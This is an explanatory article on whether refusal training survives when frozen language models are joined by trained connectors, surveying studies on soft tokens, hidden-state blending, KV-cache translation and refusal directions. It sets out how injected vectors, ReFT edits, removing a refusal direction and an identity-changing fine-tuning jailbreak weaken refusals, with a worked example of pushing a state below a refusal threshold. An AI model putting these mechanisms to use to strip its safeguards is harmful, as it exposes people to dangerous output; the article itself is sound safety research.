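# Does alignment survive when frozen language models are joined by trained connectors?

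## Frozen models, connectors and the behaviour in question

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set during training. Builders can join two language models, or a language model and a network that encodes images or sound, by training a small additional network that carries information from one to the other while leaving the original weights unchanged. The unchanged networks are called frozen models, the small trained network is the connector (papers also call it a link, mapper, projector, adapter or interface), and the whole is a composed system. The sender is the model whose internal state goes into the connector. The receiver is the model that takes in the connector's output and produces the answer.

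Builders have several reasons to join models this way. When models exchange written messages, the sender has to generate the text piece by piece and the receiver has to process all of it again. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of eighteen methods for passing internal states directly, reports that one written token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, so a short message may leave out the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives to what it wrote. A connector also requires training relatively few weights. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained 27.3 million weights to join two models of about three billion each. The drawback is that people can no longer read what passes between the models.

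Builders usually join models that have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some builders hold that this training carries over to the combined system because the models' weights do not change. Other researchers have tested combined systems and found that refusals often weaken.

### Layers, hidden states and the KV cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds a correction to the list at every token position. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, write this as

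h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, i.e. the list of numbers by which the model represents a token at that depth, and f_ℓ is the computation that the layer performs. The two models in their experiments have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. From the last hidden state the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

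Two models may both represent each token with 4,096 numbers and still be unable to use each other's hidden states, because training gives each model its own coordinate system. A connector is therefore needed to convert one model's hidden states into the other's coordinates.

In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves between tokens through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the values of the best-matching tokens contribute most to the result. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The model first processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache (prefill), then uses the cache to generate the answer token by token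 (decode). During decode, the model has access to the prompt only through the cache, so changing the cache can matter as much as changing the prompt.

### Where behaviour comes from, and what freezing does

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals, or uses ratings from people or another model to adjust the weights towards answers that score better. Instruction tuning and safety training overlap a good deal. Some researchers also try to shape a model's dispositions earlier through the choice of pretraining data, which is called alignment pretraining.

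All of this ends up in the same weights. An ordinary language model has no separate module for refusals, and nothing checks a request before the layers process it. A company may put a filter around its product, but that filter is another program.

During training, software computes an error, called the loss, and uses its gradient to work out which small change to each weight would reduce it. It then applies those changes. Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged. The gradient still passes backwards through the frozen receiver to the connector, so the connector learns to produce inputs that move this particular receiver's outputs towards the answers in the training data.

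### Ways of joining frozen models

The simplest place for a connector to write is the receiver's input. There it puts soft tokens, vectors that stand where the embeddings of words would stand but need not match any word. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, turn a last-layer hidden state h of one model into an input for the next by

R(h) = W₃h + W₂σ(W₁h)

where the W are trained matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first term translates h directly and the second corrects the translation.

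Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, measured how much soft tokens can differ from word embeddings. They trained connectors from frozen speech encoders into frozen language models and compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model, the typical word embedding has a similarity of 0.63 with its nearest neighbour among the other embeddings. The typical soft token has a similarity of only 0.12 to 0.135 with its nearest word embedding. The model still transcribed clean recordings with about three errors per hundred words when it used the better of the two encoders. So a text-only model can respond sensibly to inputs far from anything in its vocabulary.

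A connector can also write further up, into the hidden states of a middle layer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dead Weights, Live Signals*, who link five frozen language models in a graph, use the blend

h′ = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖z

Here h is the receiver's hidden state, z is the incoming vector, and α is the share given to z (0.25 in their system). The length of h, ‖h‖, brings z to the receiver's scale. *AI Mindmeld* (Golkar, Kovalic and Ho, 2026) applies a similar blend at several layers to bring information from protein and molecule models into frozen language models. Its version learns α for each layer and keeps the length of h unchanged. In its comparisons, writing once at a well-chosen inner layer worked better than writing once at the input, and writing at six layers worked best on average.

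KV caches offer another route. When a conversation moves from one model to another, the second normally has to process the whole history again, and *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives the saving of that work as the reason to translate the cache instead. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, have both models process the prompt and then add to the receiver's cache at each layer n a term that the connector F computes from both caches:

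C′_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_n)

where C_n is the receiver's cache at that layer and S_n the sender's cache at the matching one. The receiver then decodes from C′ in place of C. A learned gate decides, layer by layer, whether the added term enters at all. Not every such exchange needs training. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that simply interpolates between two models' caches, but it requires caches of identical dimensions, and the experiments stayed within one model family with one tokenizer.

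Cross-attention is an older relative of these designs. In 2024 Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, introduced CALM, in which a large frozen model attends to the hidden states of a small frozen one. A trained projection brings the small model's state H_A to the right width, a trained attention layer takes its queries from the large model's state H_B and its keys and values from the projected H_A, and the result joins the large model's own state:

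H′_B = H_B + cross(proj(H_A), H_B)

The paper's clearest test used a small model that had memorised 25,000 made-up names, each standing for a number, and a large model that could do arithmetic but had never seen the names. Alone, the small model solved 0.7% of sums written with the names, and the large model solved none. Joined, they solved 84.3%, although the connector's training examples covered only a fifth of the names. The paper's argument is that intact weights preserve existing capabilities, and in this test those capabilities were almost fully preserved. The joined models scored 72.0% on plain arithmetic, against 73.7% for the large model alone, and 92.9% on replacing names with numbers, against 98.1% for the small model alone.

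NinaXander takes models apart more than the other designs do. Kotama and colleagues run the first layers of one frozen model, convert the hidden state once, and run the remaining layers of another. One parent, Pythia, is a Transformer with a growing cache, while the other, RWKV, is a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size summary instead. The connector has an encoder and a decoder for each model. It is trained so that each model's hidden state can be recovered after encoding and decoding, and so that the two models' encodings of the same token agree, which lets the encoder of one feed the decoder of the other. With five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV, the KV cache was 84.4% smaller than a full Transformer's, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from that of RWKV alone. But no combination matched Pythia, the stronger parent, and prediction of Wikipedia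 text, which was not in the connector's training data, became much worse. The conversion recovered only 56 to 59% of the variance in the other model's hidden states. The design also has an unusual consequence for safety, because the first layers of the second model never run and so those frozen weights have no influence on the answer.

In the designs so far the influence runs mostly one way. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, couple two frozen models in both directions at every step of generation. The primary model writes the answer while an auxiliary model operates a tool, such as a calculator. In the direction from primary to auxiliary the update is

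h_a ← (1 − s)h_a + s·f(h_p)

where f is a trained translation network and s, a number between 0 and 1, comes from a trained gate that takes the auxiliary's own hidden state as its input. The reverse direction works the same way. At s = 0 the model runs as if uncoupled, and at s = 1 the translated state replaces its own.

With two copies of a half-billion-weight model, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 37.7% for the primary alone to 95.7%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. Flamant and colleagues tried 889 configurations of the coupling, and none matched the primary's own score on GSM8K. They suggest that the injected signals disturb reasoning that the model already does well and that the calculator does little to help. When they removed the calculator after training, the pair scored 29.2% on arithmetic, worse than the primary alone. These losses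 of skill are not direct evidence about safety, but they show that a model with unchanged weights can behave worse inside a composed system than on its own.

### What the connector learns to do

A full description of a connector includes both where it writes and its training objective. Most connectors are trained with one of two kinds of objective.

A task-trained connector learns from questions with known correct answers. If q is a question, y its answer and z the connector's output, training minimises the average of

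−log p(y | q, z)

so that the whole system gives the correct answer a high probability. Cache-to-Cache, CALM and the Bicameral Model all work this way. The formula has no term for refusals. Unless the training data contain harmful requests, the loss is the same whether the system would still refuse them or not.

A state-matching connector has a different target, the internal state that the receiver would have computed had it read the text itself. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, translate caches between model families and penalise the squared distance

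Σ_ℓ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖²

between the receiver's hidden states with the translated cache, ĥ, and those of the native run, h, in which the receiver works alone on the original text. If this distance were zero for every text, the receiver would answer exactly as it does natively, refusals included. No real connector gets to zero, and a fit on one sort of text need not hold on another.

Some systems combine the two objectives. Golkar and colleagues first train their connectors to match reference states inside the language model, then train them further on answers to questions.

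### The question in exact terms

Huzaifa and colleagues give the formal statement that fits most of these systems. The receiver alone draws its answer y to a query q from a probability distribution p(y | q). In the composed system the connector f first turns the sender's internal state into z = f(h_s(q)), and the receiver then draws its answer from p(y | q, z). The letter p stands for the same function with the same weights in both cases. What differs is the condition, and so what has to be shown is that answers drawn under the new condition keep the properties that matter. (In NinaXander, and for any text that reaches the receiver only as a translated cache, the receiver does not process that text itself, and its content comes in through z alone.)

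Freezing guarantees that removing the connector restores the original p(y | q) exactly. Golkar and colleagues note that in their design, the language model's computation is likewise unchanged on a prompt with no slot for an injected vector. The guarantee does not cover prompts on which the connector is active.

Let J(q, y) be a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the answer y carries out a harmful request q. The connector's effect on that request is the average of J over answers from p(y | q, z) minus its average over answers from p(y | q). By a standard result, this difference cannot be larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the greatest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. Researchers can therefore show that a property has survived either by scoring the answers directly or by showing that the distributions are close. The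 bound applies to each query separately, so closeness on mathematics problems does not imply closeness on requests for weapons.

### Three meanings of alignment

Papers on composed systems speak of preserving "alignment" or "safety" as if it were one thing. The words cover at least three:

- the refusal of harmful requests;
- general dispositions, such as honesty, which show in harmless conversations as much as in dangerous ones;
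- values or goals, meaning the outcomes that a model's behaviour tends to favour across many situations, particularly when it acts with little supervision.

A model may refuse every request for malware and still flatter its users or invent sources, and a connector might weaken refusals without affecting honesty. Nearly all measurements of composed systems concern refusals, no doubt because these are easy to test with a short prompt and an automatic judge that decides whether the answer complied. Such results support claims about refusals, but they are weak evidence about honesty and weaker still about goals.

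The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share or degree to which a system carries out harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many papers call it attack success rate even when nobody is attacking anything. Five sets of prompts recur, and the sizes of the first four are those that Huzaifa and colleagues used:

- HarmBench: 200 harmful requests, with a trained classifier that judges whether an answer complies.
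- StrongREJECT: 313 forbidden requests, with an evaluator that gives a graded score for how far the answer really helps.
- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful requests, meant for comparing jailbreaks, i.e. prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- AdvBench: 520 harmful instructions, from early work on automated attacks against aligned models.
- XSTest: 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

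Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Huzaifa and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier to score answers to HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, but use StrongREJECT's own evaluator for StrongREJECT. They then average the four results, so their overall figure mixes a percentage of answers with a degree of helpfulness.

XSTest measures the opposite fault, over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A composed system that refused every request would score a perfect 0 for harmful compliance, and so would one whose connector had reduced the receiver's output to gibberish.

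## The case that frozen weights carry alignment over

Armstrong and colleagues gave the plainest statement of the optimistic view in April 2026. They write that keeping the models' weights frozen "ensures that alignment properties established during pretraining are preserved throughout composition". Their ethics statement extends this claim to safety and instruction tuning. This matters because developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, and all five models joined in the paper are instruction-tuned.

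### A graph of five frozen models

Three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, each read the question. From each one the system takes the hidden state of the last token, nine tenths of the way up the layers, and scales it to length 1. Trained matrices W map the three states into a shared space of 1,024 numbers, where the system averages them:

z = (W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + W₃h₃) / 3

The system resizes this average to match the width of two larger models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which receive the same question. It blends the result into their hidden states three quarters of the way through their layers. Two more matrices map the larger models' states into a second shared space, where a small output network attends to both sets of states and assigns a probability to each of four possible answers. Like other task-trained connectors, these learn only from the correct answers.

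The gradient has to pass backwards through a frozen model to reach the first three matrices. In a trial with two models, it arrived about 13% as strong as it was at the output, which was enough to learn from. Together, the five matrices and the output network have 17.6 million trained weights, compared with about 12 billion frozen ones.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the graph on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (school science exams), OpenBookQA (a science fact combined with common sense) and MMLU (57 academic subjects). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

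| | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 75.9 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| Majority vote of the five models | 79.1 | 74.8 | 56.8 |
| Classifier trained on one model's hidden states | 78.2 | 77.6 | 60.5 |
| Graph of five models | 87.3 | 82.8 | 67.2 |

The classifier in the third row had about as many trained weights as the graph, or somewhat more, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. But each result comes from a single run, and Armstrong and colleagues advise caution about the 1.2-point margin on MMLU.

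The ethics statement also states that the graph adds no capabilities beyond those of its parts, and the ARC-Challenge results fit this fairly well. The graph correctly answered ten questions that all five models got wrong. The published figures imply about 63 such questions, so random guessing among four options would be expected to get more than ten right. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing correct answers that at least one of the models had already given.

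### Why freezing should help

The best argument for this view starts with models whose weights are not frozen. Fine-tuning them, i.e. training them further on new data, can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned two models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and then gave them harmful requests from three test sets. Gemma-2-2B complied with 39 to 46% of the requests, and Llama-3.1-8B with 34 to 39%. In a separate series of runs, the Llama model's rate before fine-tuning was 7%. Fine-tuning it on medical exam questions or on general instructions gave similar results, between 33 and 40%.

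A larger experiment gave less uniform results. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten points in 84 of them. The effect depended mostly on the kind of data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions made from seven of the models with the standard recipe. GSM8K and the medical questions mostly had little effect on refusals. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

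The two papers report conflicting results for Llama-3.1-8B. After training on GSM8K or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' runs, and with a third or more in Asif and Amiri's. The papers used different training recipes, requests and judges, any of which may explain the gap. Cao and colleagues repeated every setting with three random seeds and had two judges label the answers, so their result probably deserves more weight. It also implies that the benefit of freezing depends on the training data. Freezing protects most when the data look like ordinary instructions and answers. The graph's connectors were trained on exam questions, and a builder who fine-tuned the models on such questions instead might well have lost few refusals.

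Freezing even some of a model's layers can help preserve its alignment. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples meant to give it a new, obedient identity. The paper reports a jailbreak rate of 99.80% with no layers frozen, 79.61% with the bottom three frozen, and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen. This attack can't be used on a fully frozen model because it requires changing the weights.

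Builders of speech systems make a similar argument about skills. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) connects a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model, and says that freezing the language model prevents "catastrophic forgetting of reasoning ability". *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) inserts new trainable layers between the frozen layers of a text model. The resulting model could still follow written instructions to translate or summarise, whereas full fine-tuning on speech destroyed that ability completely. If freezing protects translation, it is reasonable to expect some protection for refusals too, since both are learned behaviours stored in the same weights.

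#### Refusal in particular weights

There is also direct evidence that refusal behavior is stored in weights and can be transferred by copying them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had been safety-trained. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted refusals by hand. The main experiments used sets of at most 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. To check the results, they repeated the experiments on one pair with 100 such prompts.

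Besides attention, each Transformer layer has an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the larger test, copying all the attention weights produced 8 refusals out of 100, and copying all the MLP weights produced 61. Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one block at a time, each time choosing the block that raised refusals most. The search picked layers 8 to 11 first in both pairs and on all three original test sets.

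This is among the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. If a model that never had safety training starts refusing once it receives the right weights, then those weights carry much of the behaviour, and freezing leaves them all unchanged.

In the same experiments, however, an intact block of safety-trained weights could increase or reduce refusals, depending on the weights around it. Layers 8 to 11 on their own produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Six of the seven blocks together produced 64, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. In the other pair, on one test set of 30 prompts, going from six blocks to seven cut refusals from 8 to 4. These drops are small and the prompts were selected for contrast, but similar drops occurred in five of the six original searches. In a related test, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that freezing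 the layers where refusal could be restored did not preserve refusal once an attacker trained the remaining layers on enough harmful examples, though it helped when there were only a few.

Neither experiment involved a connector, and a composed system keeps all the original weights. But the experiments cast doubt on the inference that if a model's weights carry refusal, any system containing those weights will refuse too.

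#### A connector that is usually idle

Golkar and colleagues offer a more limited form of preservation that is easier to defend. In their Latent Interconnect Protocol, a prompt can contain a slot, a placeholder token where the name of a protein or molecule might go. The connector writes into the language model's hidden states only at the slot, and later tokens take up the information through ordinary attention. If a prompt has no slot, the connector is idle, so the language model's computation is unchanged.

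Freezing the language model's weights avoids retraining it for each new specialist model. That retraining would be extremely expensive for the largest language model used, Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. One frozen copy can serve any number of connectors, and adding a connector affects neither the language model nor the connectors already in use. Safety tests already run on the language model with ordinary text also remain valid for ordinary text, whereas they would all have to be repeated after fine-tuning.

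### What is preserved, and when

"Freezing preserves alignment" can mean that the weights are unchanged, that each model behaves as before while its connector is idle, or that the composed system behaves acceptably while the connector is running. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

That the weights are unchanged is true by construction, and it guarantees less than it seems to. The fine-tuning runs that weakened refusals in *RefusalGuard*, and most of those in Cao and colleagues' grid, used a method called LoRA. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B and computes with

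W′ = W + BA

LoRA never alters the original weights W, and deleting the trained addition BA restores the original model exactly. In that sense a LoRA-tuned model is also a frozen model with a small trained addition, and it can still lose its refusals. Defenders of freezing can correctly reply that LoRA changes what each layer computes from a given input, whereas a connector changes only the input. But both methods allow the original model to be restored, so that ability cannot be what protects refusals.

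The claim about idle connectors holds for the Latent Interconnect Protocol on prompts without a slot. It also holds for the speech model with inserted layers, since removing those layers recovers the original exactly. In Armstrong and colleagues' graph, the software attaches the injection before each pass through the models and detaches it afterwards, so any of the five models used separately is unaffected. But the graph uses the injection on every question, so its connectors are never idle. The claim therefore does not apply to "the composed system", which is the subject of the ethics statement.

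Whether the running system behaves acceptably has to be tested by experiment. Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of exam questions but did not test safety, so their results don't show how the system handles harmful requests. Other researchers who measured linked models' compliance with harmful requests have often found that it rose.

The graph as built could not have been tested for refusals. Its output network selects one of four answers and is trained only to select the right one, so it would have to pick an answer even to a dangerous question. The graph is safe in another way, because it cannot write instructions for anything, but that safety comes from the trained output network and would disappear if a builder replaced that network with one that generates text. Armstrong and colleagues list open-ended generation among the things they have not tested.

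The design also bypasses part of what instruction tuning does. The graph reads the hidden states of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B rather than the words they would have produced. Mistral-7B scored 66.0% on MMLU when answering in words, while a classifier trained on its hidden states scored 60.5%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had shaped the model's output probabilities in a way that is not visible in the hidden state alone. If they are right, a system that reads only hidden states can lose an effect of instruction tuning even though no weight has changed. That counts against the part of the ethics statement that mentions instruction tuning, although the example concerns accuracy, and refusals might behave differently.

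#### Changes of function under fixed weights

Ablations by Armstrong and colleagues, which varied one part of the design at a time, show how much the behaviour of frozen models depends on the connector. They tested four values of α, the connector's share of the blended state, with the same frozen weights each time. On ARC-Challenge the graph scored 86.0% at α = 0.10, 86.6% at 0.25 and 87.0% at 0.50. At 0.75 it scored 24.4%, about what guessing among four answers would give.

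The frozen models' knowledge remained available at values of α up to 0.50, and the graph used it well. A defender could fairly argue from this that moderate injection does not destroy everything the models have learned. But the evidence is accuracy on science questions, which training was meant to improve. The training objective did not support refusals in the same way, and nobody measured them at any value of α.

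The graph also gave wrong answers to 95 of the 1,165 test questions, or 8.2%, that at least one of the five models had answered correctly on its own. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a drawback of the injection. This is a strict standard, since a question counts as lost even if only the weakest model had it right, and any method of combining five models' answers will discard some correct ones. Combining models also complicates the claim that alignment is preserved, because five models from five developers will not all refuse the same requests. If one would refuse and four would comply, there is no single behaviour to preserve, and the trained parts determine which model counts. In this graph they favour Phi-3-mini. Removing it lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 7.8 points, while removing Mistral-7B lowered it by 0.5. Mistral-7B's safety training could therefore have almost no influence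 on the answer even with its weights intact.

The same researchers had already shown that injected states can change what a frozen model writes. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) set out to do this. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states of a "teacher" model to those of a "student", and injected the translated state while the student was answering. They then counted how many answers the injection corrected, using only questions that the teacher had right and the student had wrong. Across 20 pairs of models, it corrected 14 to 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 8.5 to 43.3% on GSM8K. These are the best of 128 settings for each pair, so typical results would be lower. The experiment also left out questions that the student already had right, so it does not measure how many correct answers the injection would have spoiled.

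The earlier paper's ethics section is more cautious. It warns that the method could "steer model outputs in undesirable directions as readily as beneficial ones", without any weight update or sign visible to the user. This is hard to reconcile with the later paper's claim that unchanged weights ensure alignment.

The earlier paper also applied maps fitted on TruthfulQA to GSM8K, and vice versa. It measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA averaged 0.34 on held-out TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, which is far worse than predicting the average. A connector trained on science questions could fail in a similar way on a request for malware. The graph's connectors are trained differently, through the loss on the final answer, so the result does not transfer directly to them. It does show that good behaviour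 on the training subject is poor evidence of good behaviour on other subjects.

Golkar and colleagues found milder failures in their own system. Their language models sometimes described an injected protein as a familiar word or as a different protein. All three models, including the one with a trillion weights, predicted protein properties less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Although their pretraining and instruction tuning were intact, the models had never been trained to read such inputs and did not reliably recognize them.

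#### Refusals lost on a frozen model

Cao and colleagues' work suggests that refusals might be vulnerable just before the answer begins. They fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states of each original chat model, to separate harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. So a model can retain the information that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Fine-tuning causes this change by altering the weights, but a connector that writes into hidden states could in principle change the same states directly.

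*RefusalGuard* includes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Besides LoRA, Asif and Amiri used a method called ReFT, which keeps the whole language model frozen and trains small edits to its hidden states:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here W, R and b are trained, and R has few rows, so each edit changes the hidden state in only a few directions. The blend in Armstrong and colleagues' graph can be written in the same form, as h′ = h + α(‖h‖z − h). In both cases, a trained component adds a vector to the hidden state of a frozen model. The main difference is that ReFT computes the edit from the model's own state, while the graph takes it from other models.

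With ReFT, harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7% to 41% over 1,000 training steps, even though the model's weights stayed frozen. When Asif and Amiri added a penalty for edits along the directions associated with refusal, compliance reached only 12%. They do not state what data they used for this comparison. Their main experiments trained on ten harmful examples, and if these runs did the same, the rise is little evidence about connectors trained on harmless tasks.

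## The case that frozen weights are not enough

In the ReFT runs, a model lost many of its refusals although its weights never moved. The argument that explains how this can happen has four steps:

1. A frozen model is a fixed function, but the same weights can produce a refusal for one input and a full answer for another.
2. In a composed system, the connector supplies part of the input.
3. Safety training shaped the function on text. A connector can supply internal states that no text produces, and developers never trained the model to refuse in those states.
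4. The connector's own training selects states by their effect on the receiver's answer. It favours whatever leads to the rewarded answer, regardless of what else that state does to the receiver.

These steps establish that unchanged weights cannot guarantee that refusals won't weaken, but not that they will. How much this should worry a builder depends on how far inputs alone can change a frozen model's behavior, and on how much the inputs it gets from a connector differ from text.

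### Steering a frozen model through its inputs

Researchers were steering frozen models with trained inputs well before anyone joined two chat models. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, froze two early language models, GPT-2 and BART, and trained a short series of vectors to stand in front of the text. At each position i the model's internal state is

h_i = P[i] if i lies in the prefix
h_i = LM(z_i, h_<i) otherwise

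where P is the trained matrix, LM the frozen model, z_i the token at position i, and h_<i the states at earlier positions. P holds values for every layer, so the model computes nothing at the prefix positions and simply attends to what it finds there. The training objective is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, but only P changes.

GPT-2 was given tables of data, such as a restaurant's name and type, to turn into sentences. A prefix of trained vectors, with about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights, did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When BART summarised news articles, a prefix did slightly worse than full fine-tuning. Written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" had failed with both models in preliminary trials, so the trained vectors produced behaviour from frozen weights that plain instructions did not.

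Li and Liang also explain that soft tokens can do everything words can and more, because a soft token is a vector that can take any value, including that of any word's embedding. Writing vectors into every layer lets them do still more. A connector differs from a prefix mainly in that it computes new vectors for each query, whereas a prefix stays the same for a whole task.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, isolated this effect in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, then looked for a prefix of six positions that would make a network predict one particular coin, which lands heads 20% of the time. The ideal predictor for the original task estimates the chance of heads as

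(k + 1) / (n + 2)

after k heads in n flips. After six flips the estimate can be 1/8, 2/8 and so on, but never 0.2, and later flips keep moving it. Genewein and colleagues tried every possible six-flip prefix, and trained vectors of the same length beat the best of them. The trained vectors put the network into internal states that no six flips could produce, and from there it predicted the coin almost perfectly. Trained vectors even turned Transformers with random, untrained weights into good predictors.

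Trained inputs also have limits. When the target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, no prefix gave optimal predictions, although changing the weights could. A prefix tends to make the network predict as if there were only one coin. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a one-layer transformer with fixed weights, there are datasets that no tuned prompt can make it memorise. The proof uses two examples that share a token, because a prompt cannot set the outputs for that token independently.

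The limits on what prefixes can do probably offer little protection for refusals. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but cannot teach it new ones. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous has usually kept what it learned about the subject in pretraining, so it would need no new skill to comply.

### A worked example of blending

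The blend in Armstrong and colleagues' graph is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that refusal depends on one direction in the hidden state, given by a vector r of length 1, and that the model refuses whenever the state's component along r is above 0.4. Let h have length 1 and a component of 0.6, so that the receiver refuses when it works alone. After blending, the component is

h′·r = (1 − α)(h·r) + α(z·r)

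With α = 0.25, this comes to 0.45 + 0.25(z·r), and the refusal disappears once z·r falls to −0.2 or below. With the same weights, the refusal stays if the incoming vector z is at right angles to r, which gives 0.45, but disappears if z has a component of −0.6 along r, which gives 0.30.

Blending can also weaken refusal by dilution, without any push against it:

| α | z at right angles to r | z with component −0.6 |
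|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Once α exceeds one third, a vector unrelated to refusal is enough to bring the component below 0.4. Accuracy on the training task would not reveal this drop. Of the four values of α that Armstrong and colleagues tried, 0.50 gave the best score on school science questions.

A small α does not limit the push either, because the graph's software does not rescale the output of the trained matrices, so training can make z longer. A vector of length 6 that points only slightly against the refusal direction (a cosine of −0.1) has a component of −0.6 along it, the same as in the example.

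Training moves z through the chain rule. If θ stands for the connector's weights and L for the loss, then

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h′) · α‖h‖ · (∂z/∂θ)

The first factor, backpropagated through the frozen layers above the injection, shows which changes to the hidden state would make the rewarded answer more likely. If the training questions include harmless ones that the receiver tends to refuse or hedge on, such as a chemistry question that sounds dangerous, training will lower the component along r because doing so reduces the loss. If the receiver already answers all the training questions without refusing or hedging, the loss hardly depends on that component, so training doesn't push it down but also doesn't correct it if it drifts.

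### What the linear picture leaves out

The example is simplified, but there is evidence for a direction like r. Researchers find such directions by averaging a model's hidden states separately over harmful and harmless requests, then subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction from a chat model's hidden states stops the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

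However, recognising harm and refusing are separate. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It measured the harmfulness direction at the last word of the request and the refusal direction at the marker that follows it, just before the answer begins. The two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 of 32. They separate between layers 20 and 28, and are nearly at right angles at layer 27. *HARC* found the same structure in five model families.

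A connector's effect may therefore depend on the layer where it injects its vector. In the middle layers, a vector that lowers refusal will tend to lower recognition of harm too. In the late layers, a vector can lower refusal with almost no effect on recognition, so the model would still represent the request as harmful while answering it. Cao and colleagues saw this combination in fine-tuned models. The graph's injection point, three quarters of the way up, would be within the range of layers where the refusal and harm-recognition directions separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody has measured these directions in the graph itself.

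Refusal also does not depend on a single point in the text. Chua and colleagues also found harmfulness and refusal directions in hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. A model's hidden states could indicate harm while it was writing a harmful answer, even when they had not done so for the request, but this later signal did not reliably stop the answer. A connector that acts only on the prompt may therefore leave the later signal intact without preserving refusal. A connector that writes at every step, as in the Bicameral Model, could disrupt both the signal and the refusal.

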